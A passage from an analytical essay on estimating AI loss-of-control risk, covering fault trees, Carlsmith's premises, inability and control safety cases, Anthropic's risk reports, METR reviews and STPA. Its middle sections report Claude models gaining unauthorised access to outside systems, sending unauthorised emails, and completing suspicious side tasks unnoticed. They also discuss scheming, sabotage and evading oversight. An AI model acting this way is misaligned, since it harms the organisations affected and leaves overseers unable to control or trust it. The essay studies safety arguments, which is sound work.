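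Even the wider interval assumes that the barriers fail independently once their probabilities are known. If we keep every central estimate but let the barriers against each threat fail together as often as those estimates allow, the total rises to 38 percent. If at least one barrier against each threat always held, the total would be zero. We cannot determine where the total falls between these extremes from the individual estimates alone.

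The authors also note that their result agrees with earlier expert estimates. This is weak confirmation, because they derived many of their inputs from the same estimates.

### Common causes and Bayesian networks

Engineers have known about this problem for a long time, and fault-tree analysts have ways of dealing with it. If the shared cause is a definite event, they can put it in the tree, as with the power supply in the fire-protection example. If they cannot identify every shared cause, they can estimate the share of a part's failures that also disable its backup. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail together once in a million demands. If 5 percent of the failures have a cause that affects both pumps, they would fail together about 51 times in a million.

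This correction works best when engineers have records of many similar pumps. AI developers have no comparable record of several safeguards failing together in a serious incident. The share may also change, since drift makes joint failures more common over time.

Management pressure is harder to represent in a fault tree than a power supply is, because a power cut stops both fire detectors, whereas a tight budget only makes failures more likely. Leveson describes how the safety analyst Johnson tried to add management factors to fault trees in the 1970s with MORT (Management Oversight and Risk Tree). She says he ended up with a general checklist of several hundred questions, such as whether supervisors had enough technical support. She thinks the list is useful for investigating accidents but too general to help much in analysing hazards beforehand.

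A Bayesian network handles such influences better. Like a fault tree, it is a diagram whose arrows form no loops, but its arrows can change the probability of an event without determining whether it happens. In the example with three barriers, "heavy pressure" would have an arrow to each barrier, and the network would give 0.073. The independent calculation needs four estimates, while the network needs eight: the probability of the threat, the probability of heavy pressure, and two failure probabilities for each barrier.

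The Netherlands Ministry of Transport's *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (2009) shows that this can be done for a large system. The researchers began with diagrams of event sequences for each kind of accident in each phase of flight, and fault trees for the causes. They then converted everything into one Bayesian network to include dependencies and the effects of management. The network can represent, for example, the relation between running out of fuel, losing an engine and breaking off a landing.

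The conversion required a few thousand numbers from accident databases, airlines, airports and experts. The Netherlands Ministry of Transport report says the data were barely enough to fill in the model, with none left to check its probabilities independently. It also warns that differences of a factor of 1.5 quickly build up to orders of magnitude, and six such errors in the same direction would put a result off by a factor of 11. In defence, it says that the experts whose opinions decide most safety spending are just as uncertain.

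That is a reasonable defence for aviation, which has records of a great many flights. A network for loss of control over AI could represent drift just as well, but most of its numbers would be guesses, so the final probability would deserve much less trust than the diagram. The network might still be worth building, because drawing an arrow from "heavy pressure" forces an analyst to decide which barriers the pressure affects.

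### Carlsmith's six premises

Probabilities can be multiplied without assuming independence if each is conditional on the earlier steps. In the example with three barriers, the first fails with probability 0.5. Its failure is evidence that the company is under pressure, so the second then fails with probability 0.82. If both have failed, the third fails with probability 0.89. Multiplying these by the threat's probability of 0.2 gives 0.073 again, with no separate entry for pressure.

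The best-known estimate of this form for AI comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. It concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as research, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what gaining power would do for them. Carlsmith calls these APS systems and estimates the probability of each premise by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

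| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in such ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
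| 5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only about 15 percent (from 40 percent to 46, for example) is enough to double the product.

The charge of assuming independence therefore fails against Carlsmith, since he gives conditional probabilities, but he may not have conditioned far enough. Premise 5 concerns a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. In that world, developers have deployed dangerous systems despite their tests. Commercial pressure may have weakened both the tests and the monitoring, in which case the remaining safeguards would probably be poor too. But damage on that scale would also frighten governments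 into acting. Poor safeguards raise the probability of premise 5 and government action lowers it, so better conditioning does not necessarily raise the estimate.

Readers can check their own conditioning by imagining that the early premises have come true. With premises 1 and 2 certain and the other numbers unchanged, the product is about 10 percent. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's original numbers should accept that figure for a world where APS systems are affordable and companies are eager to deploy them. If it seems too low, at least one of the later numbers is too low.

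### Why the product may come out too low

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that the risk by 2070 was at least 5 percent but thought that number much too low. Soares and the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, think that people who, like Carlsmith, divide an event into many stages, estimate the probability of each and multiply tend to get an answer that is too low. Yudkowsky named this the "multiple stage fallacy".

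The formula for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so any fallacy must lie in how people use it. They may condition too little on earlier stages, or they may be reluctant to give extreme probabilities. If each of six stages has a 95 percent chance given the ones before it, the event has a 74 percent chance of happening. A cautious estimator who writes 80 percent for every stage will get 26 percent. None of the six estimates looks unreasonable, and dividing the event into more stages would lower the result further.

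The same caution can inflate an estimate that adds alternatives. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes to an event makes the total far too high. If ten routes each have a 1 percent chance and someone assigns 5 percent to each, the sum is 50 percent instead of about 10 percent. The bow tie for loss of control multiplies probabilities along each path and then adds the results, so it is open to both errors, which may not cancel.

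The objection is thus a good reason to distrust a low product, but it does not show that the true probability is high. Some events do require several unlikely things to happen. An estimator could test for the bias by also dividing the opposite outcome into stages. Avoiding catastrophe might require developers to notice a problem, agree that it is serious and delay a profitable release. If the estimates for catastrophe and for safety are both 10 percent, the estimator's reluctance to give extreme probabilities has probably distorted at least one of them.

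### Missing pathways

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that analysts treat stages as required when the event could happen without them. More accurate conditional probabilities cannot correct this mistake.

Carlsmith's premise 3 is an example. It says that building safe systems is *much* harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive. But if it were only slightly harder, a hurried developer could still get it wrong. A catastrophe could then occur with premise 3 false, and the product would leave it out. The full probability has another term:

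P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and premise 3 true) + P(catastrophe and premise 3 false)

By Carlsmith's numbers, there is a 31 percent chance that premises 1 and 2 are true and premise 3 is false. If a catastrophe followed in only 5 percent of those cases, it would add 1.6 percentage points to his original estimate of 5 percent. Refining the six probabilities would not reveal this added risk, because none of them covers catastrophes that happen when premise 3 is false.

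Analysts need to ask different questions to find correlated failures and missing pathways. For Bhopal, they needed to ask what could weaken all the defences at once, and for the English batch reactor, how else the vessel could overheat. Both questions apply to Carlsmith's estimate, because commercial pressure could make several of its premises true together, and a catastrophe could happen even if one of them were false.

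## What the absence of a necessary condition still proves

An estimate like Carlsmith's needs a good probability estimate for every premise. A list of such premises also supports a simpler argument that uses only one of them. If every route to an AI takeover requires some condition C, and C is absent throughout a given period, then no takeover happens in that period.

This argument is the strongest defence of threat decomposition because it does not require knowing how a takeover would unfold. The accident at the English batch reactor depended on a gearbox signal that arrived at exactly the wrong moment. But if the operators had never put catalyst in the vessel, there would have been no reaction to cool, and the computer could have held its controls still at any time without harm. Anyone who knew that the reaction needs catalyst could have worked this out without knowing about the gearbox.

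### Why loops and timing make no difference

With a dot for AND, as before, an analyst can write a condition that every route requires outside the brackets:

Takeover = C · (everything else)

If C is false, the takeover does not happen, even if the brackets contain feedback loops that no fault tree can show or events whose order nobody knows. This holds even for a self-sustaining loop, provided it needs C to keep going. Suppose a harmful state X follows the rule X = C · (p + q · X). X may be on or off when C and q are true and p is false, as with the power and water systems that kept each other down, but it can only be off when C is false. If the loop needs C only to get started, as the fuel cell needed its battery, the absence of C rules out X only if C was absent from the beginning.

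The argument also works when errors occur together, a problem that badly undermined the multiplied estimates. If it rests on four assumptions, each with a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 8 percent, even if a single rushed manager could make all four wrong.

### Four requirements and the objections to them

Four things have to hold:

1. Every route to takeover requires C, including routes that nobody has thought of.
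2. The test that found no C would have found it if it were there.
3. C stays absent for the whole period.
4. C is absent from the deployed system, with its tools, other agents and staff, and not only from the model.

Leveson's complaint that analysts choose events subjectively counts against the claim that every route requires C. An analyst who has thought of five routes, all of which need C, has shown only that C is necessary for those five. System accidents make the problem worse because they arise from interactions that nobody anticipated.

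In Leveson's terms, developers who believe that their AI system lacks a prerequisite for harm are like a controller whose process model may be wrong, and their tests are the feedback. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An analyst who listed internet access as a prerequisite would have marked it as absent.

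Anthropic's search for such cases shows how hard it can be to establish that something did not happen. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered that set in August and found a fourth incident in it, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case of similar severity. The wider search is much better evidence than the earlier scan, but it still depends on what the first pass looked for and what Claude recognised.

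Drift threatens the third requirement. Leveson could accept the whole inference, since "C must stay absent" is a safety constraint, but she would ask who enforces it. Often nobody enforces an inability, which is just a fact about the current model, and developers are trying to make the next model more capable. A disposition that is absent at release can also grow during use through feedback loops. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the methods of safety-critical industries, offers a standard to meet. It describes the formal argument for a system's safety as a document that engineers keep developing until they decommission the system.

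The last requirement is Leveson's point that safety is a property of the system. In the coding agent example, the reviewer could widen the agent's internet access even though the agent could not.

### Necessary for one route or for all of them

People often call a condition necessary when it is necessary only for the route they have in mind. The philosopher Mackie (1965) describes this weaker relation in *Causes and Conditions*. He imagines experts who decide that a short circuit caused a house fire. They mean that the short circuit, together with inflammable material nearby and the lack of a sprinkler in the right place, was enough to cause the fire, and that the other conditions would not have been enough without it. The short circuit was not sufficient by itself, and it was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one.

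Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. "Necessary" here means only that the rest of that particular combination would not produce the effect without it. According to Strevens's *Mackie Remixed* (2007), Mackie's 1974 version of the theory uses "non-redundant" instead, which is clearer. Mackie had noted in 1965 that such a factor may be replaceable, because something else might complete the same combination. For example, an AI system that lacks a skill may have a tool that does the same job.

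What Mackie calls a minimal sufficient condition is a minimal cut set under another name. Suppose a tree has two of them, {a, b, c} and {a, d, e}. With a plus sign for OR:

Top event = a·b·c + a·d·e = a · (b·c + d·e)

Both a and b are INUS conditions, but they support different safety arguments. The top event can still happen without b, through a, d and e, but it cannot happen without a, because both sets include a. Mackie notes, as a special case, that a factor that appears in every minimal sufficient condition is itself necessary.

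Now someone discovers a third route, {f, g}:

Top event = a · (b·c + d·e) + f·g

The tests that found a absent were sound, and both of the older routes still need it, but its absence no longer rules out the top event. Before the discovery, there were five minimal ways to guarantee safety: remove a, or remove one of b and c together with one of d and e. Now there are ten, because each of the five must also include removing f or g. Even the shortest removes two conditions, so no single absence is enough.

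Anthropic judged in February 2026 that its best model was far from able to fully automate research and development, and rated the risk very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that AI might speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully, and that this could also contribute to the threat. If METR is right, full automation is an INUS condition of the threat, and showing that a model can't achieve it rules out only one route to it.

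Hopkins's "but-for" causes can mislead in the same way. After a fire, an investigator can establish that the short circuit was necessary on that occasion by showing that no other sufficient combination of conditions was present. Mackie calls such a condition necessary *post factum*. Someone arguing that an AI system is safe needs a condition that is necessary for every combination that could occur, and even a perfect investigation of one accident cannot establish that.

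Mackie also observed that the question "What causes influenza?" is incomplete until we know which people it is about. For people in general, the answer includes the virus, but for people already exposed to it, the answer must be whatever separates those who fall ill from the others. A list of AI prerequisites must likewise specify which cases it covers. Expert skill in breaking into networks may be necessary for an AI system that acts alone, but unnecessary for one whose users are experts.

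### The cyber template of 2024

Developers use the missing-condition argument in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest version is the inability argument, that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument for the models of the time by listing capabilities the system must lack, but does not claim that such a case would be sound.

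Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out the details of the inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They chose this argument because it was the simplest and best understood, and they wrote that developers were already largely relying on it, whether or not the developers stated it. Their template is now a historical document, but it shows clearly where the assumptions enter.

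The argument starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to test results. For familiar kinds of attack, developers describe combinations of attacker, method and target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developers then choose tasks to stand in for that work, typically "capture the flag" exercises in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. They set a threshold that the model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. They then test the model and argue that its low score shows a real inability.

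Most of these steps depend on a side-claim that nothing relevant is missing. Someone has to justify the choice of attack scenarios and show that the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues leave some of these side-claims as assumptions without evidence, including that they have identified all the main reasons a test might understate a model's ability. They call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

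One of the template's side-claims, that every attack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition and needs no evidence. The division is complete in the same uninformative way as the "other" branches in ASI-PATH. Goemans and colleagues offer no inability argument for novel attacks. Instead, developers would watch for them after release, revise the safety case and, if necessary, take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might come faster than anyone could respond, that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and that nobody can effectively withdraw an open-source model once others have copied it.

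So even in a template devoted to inability, a system of monitoring and response must deal with unforeseen routes. Leveson would recognise this system as a control structure, with feedback that may be too slow and a controller under commercial pressure. Goemans and colleagues suggest her method, STPA, as one source of evidence that developers have divided the overall risk properly.

Developers also need not test every conventional attack. Goemans and colleagues recommend covering at least the easiest ones, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumes that advanced skill requires basic skill, which is reasonable for people. But a model with very uneven abilities could fail at simple exercises and still succeed at one unusual, difficult task.

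The template is strongest on how to test. For the most capable attackers, evaluators should give the model tools, software that lets it work through many steps, and extra training on the task, until further effort brings little improvement. They should also set the threshold low enough to leave a margin in case outsiders later find better ways to use the model. This partly meets the requirement about the deployed system. It doesn't address evaluators' incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on, which Goemans and colleagues list as a weakness and propose to check through outside review.

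In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind applied the same logic to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They tested frontier models for two abilities they considered prerequisites: reasoning about how people oversee them and reasoning about their own situation. None of the models showed a worrying level of either. If both are prerequisites, the absence of one is enough to rule out scheming, and nobody has to find out what the model is trying to achieve. But the result applied only to models of that time, and progress in general reasoning is likely to improve both abilities.

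### When the capability is there

Once a model can do the dangerous thing, its developer needs to argue that some other condition necessary for the harm is missing. Goemans and colleagues describe two alternatives to inability. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards prevent the model from causing the harm, so the missing condition is a failure of the safeguards. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but consistently behaves well, so the missing condition is a dangerous disposition.

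Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February uses all three kinds of argument for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model:

| Threat | Main reason for reassurance | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | The model lacks the capability | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Automated research | The model lacks the capability | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Safeguards | Very low but not negligible |
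| Sabotage by the model | No dangerous goals found, plus monitoring | Very low but not negligible |

A risk can be rated high even when the developer believes its model lacks a necessary capability. Anthropic believes Opus 4.6 can't help well-resourced groups make novel weapons, but it rates this risk highest because it considers the whole threat inherently uncertain. Anthropic could not claim inability for known weapons, since the model has extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, so it relies on automatic filters, checks on users exempt from those filters, and payments to people who find weaknesses.

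The sabotage argument best shows what changes when a safety argument has to rely on a model's dispositions. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic (2025) had practised the argument on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. That model had not reached the capability threshold at which Anthropic expected to need such an argument, so the company's policy did not yet depend on the result.

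For Opus 4.6, Anthropic made four claims:

- Its usual training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals.
- Its tests found no evidence of such goals.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
- The model has limited ability to reason without leaving a readable record or to carry out complex long-term plans, which makes ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring.

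Two of the four are still inability arguments. Anthropic needs them because a dangerous disposition, unlike most missing skills, could give a model a reason to behave well during a test. A model that cannot write working code will fail a coding test whatever its goals. So the argument from good behaviour depends on the model being unable to fake it, and that inability can disappear as models improve. In one targeted test, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when evaluators told it to. Anthropic found this concerning, but not enough to undermine its other conclusions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes a separate section on secret keeping among the relevant capabilities.

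Dispositions are also harder to rule out because they depend on circumstances. Evaluators testing a capability can give the model every advantage and stop when extra help no longer raises its score, but they don't know which circumstances would bring out a disposition. If they watch 3,000 representative sessions and see no misconduct, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If the deployed system runs a million sessions a day, that still allows as many as 1,000 cases of misconduct daily. And the sessions are representative only if they include the rare situations in which misconduct would matter most.

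Anthropic acknowledges this limit. It says it knows of no way to fully rule out new forms of misconduct in situations it did not test, and it assumes that rare ones may exist. It also reports that Vending-Bench 2, an evaluation not meant to measure whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions, revealed mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic had not expected from the results of its main tests.

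Anthropic's description of the threat has another gap. A model might commit sabotage because it pursues dangerous goals persistently, pursues them only in some situations, or makes innocent mistakes where the stakes are high. Persistent dangerous goals are therefore an INUS condition, and their absence leaves the other two routes open. The tests did find overeager behaviour, such as sending unauthorised emails to finish a task. Anthropic attributes this to a simple wish to complete assigned work and thinks it unlikely to contribute to the sabotage it worries about. That may be right, but the conclusion now depends on judging which dispositions are dangerous, as well as on whether the model has any.

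METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage argument and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is sensible evidence against a common disposition but weaker against a rare one, and it depends on people noticing incidents. The January incident that Anthropic discovered in August involved an early version of the same model. It happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR's statement, but it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

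### When several claims depend on one

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* extends the argument to more capable models, including an internal-only model it calls Model 2. The argument now has eight claims, the first of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, quotes the definition of such capabilities as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on.

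*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this the most important claim, because many other claims rely on the absence of observed misconduct as evidence that there is none. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely Anthropic would be to notice misconduct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that only a dangerous model would show warning signs. If a dangerous model would show them nine times in ten, a clean record reduces the chance of danger to about 1 percent. If it would show them only two times in ten, a clean record reduces that chance to about 8 percent.

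Many of the other arguments fail if the first claim is false, so it plays the same role as the shared power supply in the fire-protection system. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges this dependence. He thinks the claim is probably true for now and will become less so.

Anthropic cannot argue that misconduct it has already seen is absent, so it argues instead that the expected harm is low and that it would probably catch a serious problem in time. For reversible harm inside the company, the second claim is itself a chain: a harmful model would probably try repeatedly, many attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then respond effectively. Mowshowitz doubts the detection step, pointing out that Anthropic failed to notice its models' unintended internet access until events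 at OpenAI prompted it to look back. A safeguards argument holds only if monitoring works in practice, so it must address evidence like this.

Other claims concern whether the list is complete. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe, ranging from deliberately poor work on safety research to interference in government decisions, and its seventh claim is that these are enough. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the reasoning unsatisfying, since it seems to amount to saying that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and these are the ones it found. Mowshowitz adds that success against the eight listed dangers would be strong evidence about unlisted ones only if Anthropic had not prepared specifically for those eight.

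Anthropic also narrowed its definition of the threat. According to Mowshowitz, the August definition excludes careless code and honest mistakes, which the February version included. Like Barrett and Baum's choice of top event, the narrower definition makes one condition necessary, here misalignment, but it no longer covers a disaster caused by a careless agent. Mowshowitz thinks the exclusion is a mistake because he sees most of the harm in OpenAI's recent incidents as incidental to what its agents were trying to do.

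Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its overall rating for this threat from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating but rejects the claim that eight pathways are enough. His position is consistent, because the risk can be low even when an argument fails to prove it. A heading in his *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* similarly describes METR as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

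Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing. Reviewers who have only the report can check whether the conclusion follows from the stated evidence and whether the list of routes has obvious gaps. They would need access to the models, the transcripts and the staff to check that a disposition is absent or that the monitoring would have caught it. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews.

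## What systems-theoretic analysis has found that other methods missed

A safety argument based on the absence of a prerequisite for harm fails if analysts have missed a route to harm, so they would gain a lot from a method that reliably uncovered more routes. The developers of STPA, the hazard analysis method based on Leveson's STAMP model, claim to have one. In their handbook for the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) write that in every comparison with fault trees and other traditional methods, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They cite presentations at STAMP and STPA workshops as evidence, but the published studies support a more modest claim.

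### The four steps, applied to an aircraft's brakes

The handbook's main example is the wheel brakes of an aircraft. The analysts first agree with stakeholders on which losses to prevent, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft. They then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in worst-case conditions, such as the aircraft leaving the runway. "Brake failure" does not count as a hazard, because naming a part this early would steer the analysts toward one kind of cause. They then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as the requirement that the aircraft stay on the runway. So far the method differs little from fault-tree analysis, since choosing a hazard is much like choosing a top event.

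Next, the analysts draw the control structure. The flight crew can apply the brakes themselves or arm a computer, the brake control unit, to do it automatically on landing. For each controller, the analysts list its responsibilities, work out what information it needs to meet them, and check that it receives that information. The brake unit has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs a wheel speed reading to detect one. If the diagram doesn't show the unit receiving that reading, the analysts have found a flaw before imagining any accident.

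In the third step, they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four ways:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from automatic braking |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The aircraft lands with automatic braking armed, and the unit does not brake |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The unit brakes during a normal takeoff |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The unit brakes too long after touchdown |
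| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The unit releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe command, or why a safe command had no effect. Suppose the brake unit detects a landing through switches that register weight on the wheels. If the aircraft touches down very softly, the switches may not register, and the unit will not brake. In a similar case in Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind and its switches did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which use the engines to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots assumed that the reversers would work as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

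The third step distinguishes STPA from a fault tree more than any other. Analysts ask the same questions about every command, including commands from equipment that is working correctly, so they don't have to suspect a particular part first. The procedure also partly protects against mistakes in the diagram. If the analysts draw a command as feedback, they will skip it in the third step, but they should find it in the fourth, when they consider late or missing feedback.

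However, Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure usually leaves out purely physical relations, such as how close two parts are or how a fire would spread between them. Analysts working only from the diagram could overlook a pipe that would soak two neighbouring computers if it burst. An engineer looking for common causes of failure might well check for that. So STPA may not always find everything the older methods find.

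### Comparisons by the developers of STPA

Leveson's group made its best-known comparison using a wheel-brake system, the worked example in ARP 4761, a guide to assessing the safety of civil aircraft. The guide recommends fault trees, tables of component failures and a search for common causes. In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) argued that this process has limited effectiveness for modern aircraft. When the group applied STPA to the brake system, it found hazards that the guide's process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, people and operations.

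The guide's analysis was already in print, so the group was not working blind. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Matthew Squair pointed out that the comparison was only between a worked example and a rerun of it. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, replied that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, and agreed that engineers have to do better than the traditional methods. But he was wary of generalising from the result. His caution is reasonable, because a worked example is meant to teach a procedure and may leave out hazards that a team certifying a real aircraft would have included.

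*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a later project in which specialists from NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and other aviation bodies learned STPA and tried it on real systems. These systems had already gone through standard safety assessments, but problems had later appeared in service. The organisers did not reveal those problems until the participants had finished their analyses. The participants found real flaws in design, requirements and operation that the earlier teams had overlooked.

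More than 80 percent of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so the project is good evidence that experienced engineers other than STPA's inventors can use it. Most participants believed that STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but this finding is much weaker because they all knew by then what those problems were. Thomas is also a co-author of the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors.

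Leveson considers a 2022 study of a fertilizer plant the most scientific comparison of systems-theoretic analysis with HAZOP, the process industry's usual method. HAZOP teams look for deviations from intended operation, such as a pipe with no flow. Before the plant opened, a qualified team led by facilitators with decades of experience studied its system for removing carbon dioxide and recommended 436 actions. The team missed that a valve supplying seal gas had to close when a unit called the methanator shut down. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

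An STPA team later analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant opened. It had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well, though it could ask questions that arose from its analysis. It anticipated the causes of the fire and the necessary repairs. It also covered kinds of problem that the HAZOP team had not considered adequately, such as an automatic shutdown that works in every case but one, or a computer and an operator giving conflicting commands at the same moment.

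Because neither team knew about the fire, this is far better evidence than the wheel-brake example. But the comparison used an incident that the HAZOP team had already missed, so HAZOP could not have done better. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each independently finds half of all flaws. If researchers test only flaws that the first method missed, the second will find half of them and the first will find none. The aviation project has the same bias, since it used problems that remained after a standard assessment. To remove the bias, researchers would also have to test flaws that the older methods had caught and count how many STPA missed.

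### A controlled experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, avoided this selection problem. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Every group applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis, a table of the ways each part can fail and what would follow) to three systems, which were a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system. Each group used a different method on each system, and no two groups used the same method on the same system. The students had two hours of training before each task and then two hours to agree on a list of safety requirements for the software.

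The averages were:

| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 |

STPA took about a third longer than fault trees and yielded nearly twice as many requirements. The differences in output and time were statistically significant. Students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The extra time counts against the handbook's claim that STPA costs much less, at least for beginners.

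The column for reported requirements shows each method's share of the combined total from all three methods, so it adds up to 100 percent. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this measure "recall", but nobody had a list of the actual hazards to compare the results against. A method can therefore score well by generating many requirements, whether or not they would prevent an accident.

The measure of types is likely to favour STPA, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements partly by a classification of control flaws from one of Leveson's books, and both that classification and STPA are built on control theory. The task also suited STPA, which analysts use to derive requirements for controllers, whereas fault tree analysis mainly produces a list of minimal cut sets. STPA might have done worse than the other methods if the task had been to find the single faults that would disable an anti-lock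 brake.

The students did not know what the researchers expected, and few had experience of safety analysis. Those who did had used fault trees or FMEA, which would have helped the older methods, if anything. But the counts of requirements come from only nine group reports, three for each method. The researchers were also not entirely detached, because a student in their research group was developing software to support STPA.

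Thomas co-wrote the wheel-brake and aviation studies, and apparently the fertilizer study too. Of the four comparisons, only the Stuttgart experiment was run without the method's developers. Their involvement does not make the other results wrong. People who develop a method usually test it first, and they are more likely to apply it well. But they also choose the cases and decide what counts as a finding, so an independent group should repeat the work.

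### What engineers outside the group concluded

Research sponsored by the Electric Power Research Institute compared old and new methods on digital control systems in nuclear plants and found that no single method could deal with all the hazards. Sandia National Laboratories then developed HAZCADS, which combines STPA with fault trees. The pairing is useful because STPA can identify dangerous interactions that an analyst might not think of, and a fault tree can show which combinations of them would be enough to cause the top event.

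According to a document published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, STPA can be more effective than FMEA and related methods for hazards with systemic causes. This is much narrower than the handbook's claim that STPA finds everything.

Whether the new methods work outside research projects is a separate question. Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systemic accident analysis*, interviewed 42 safety experts in ten countries, including accident investigators, safety managers and researchers. Most of the practitioners had not heard of STAMP or two similar approaches. When asked what influenced their choice of method, 43 percent of the experts mentioned that the models were not designed with practitioners in mind, and 38 percent mentioned the need for empirical validation. Among human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment, the figures were 80 and 60 percent.

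The interviews are old, the sample was not representative, and the questions were more about investigating past accidents than anticipating future ones. Leveson reports that aviation, defence and car companies now use STPA widely and that it has international standards. But wide use does not meet the demand for validation, and in 2026 she was still calling for more scientific comparisons, including studies of whether trained analysts can perform the method well.

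### A checklist for loss of control

Researchers who apply STPA to AI have so far used it mainly to generate possible causes, without comparing it with another method. Steve Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, offer prompts for people responsible for systems that contain AI. (Steve Barrett is not the Barrett of ASI-PATH.) The prompts cover what could go wrong at each point in a control loop: how the controller makes decisions, its process model, the process it controls, the devices that carry out its commands, the sensors, and the delays between them.

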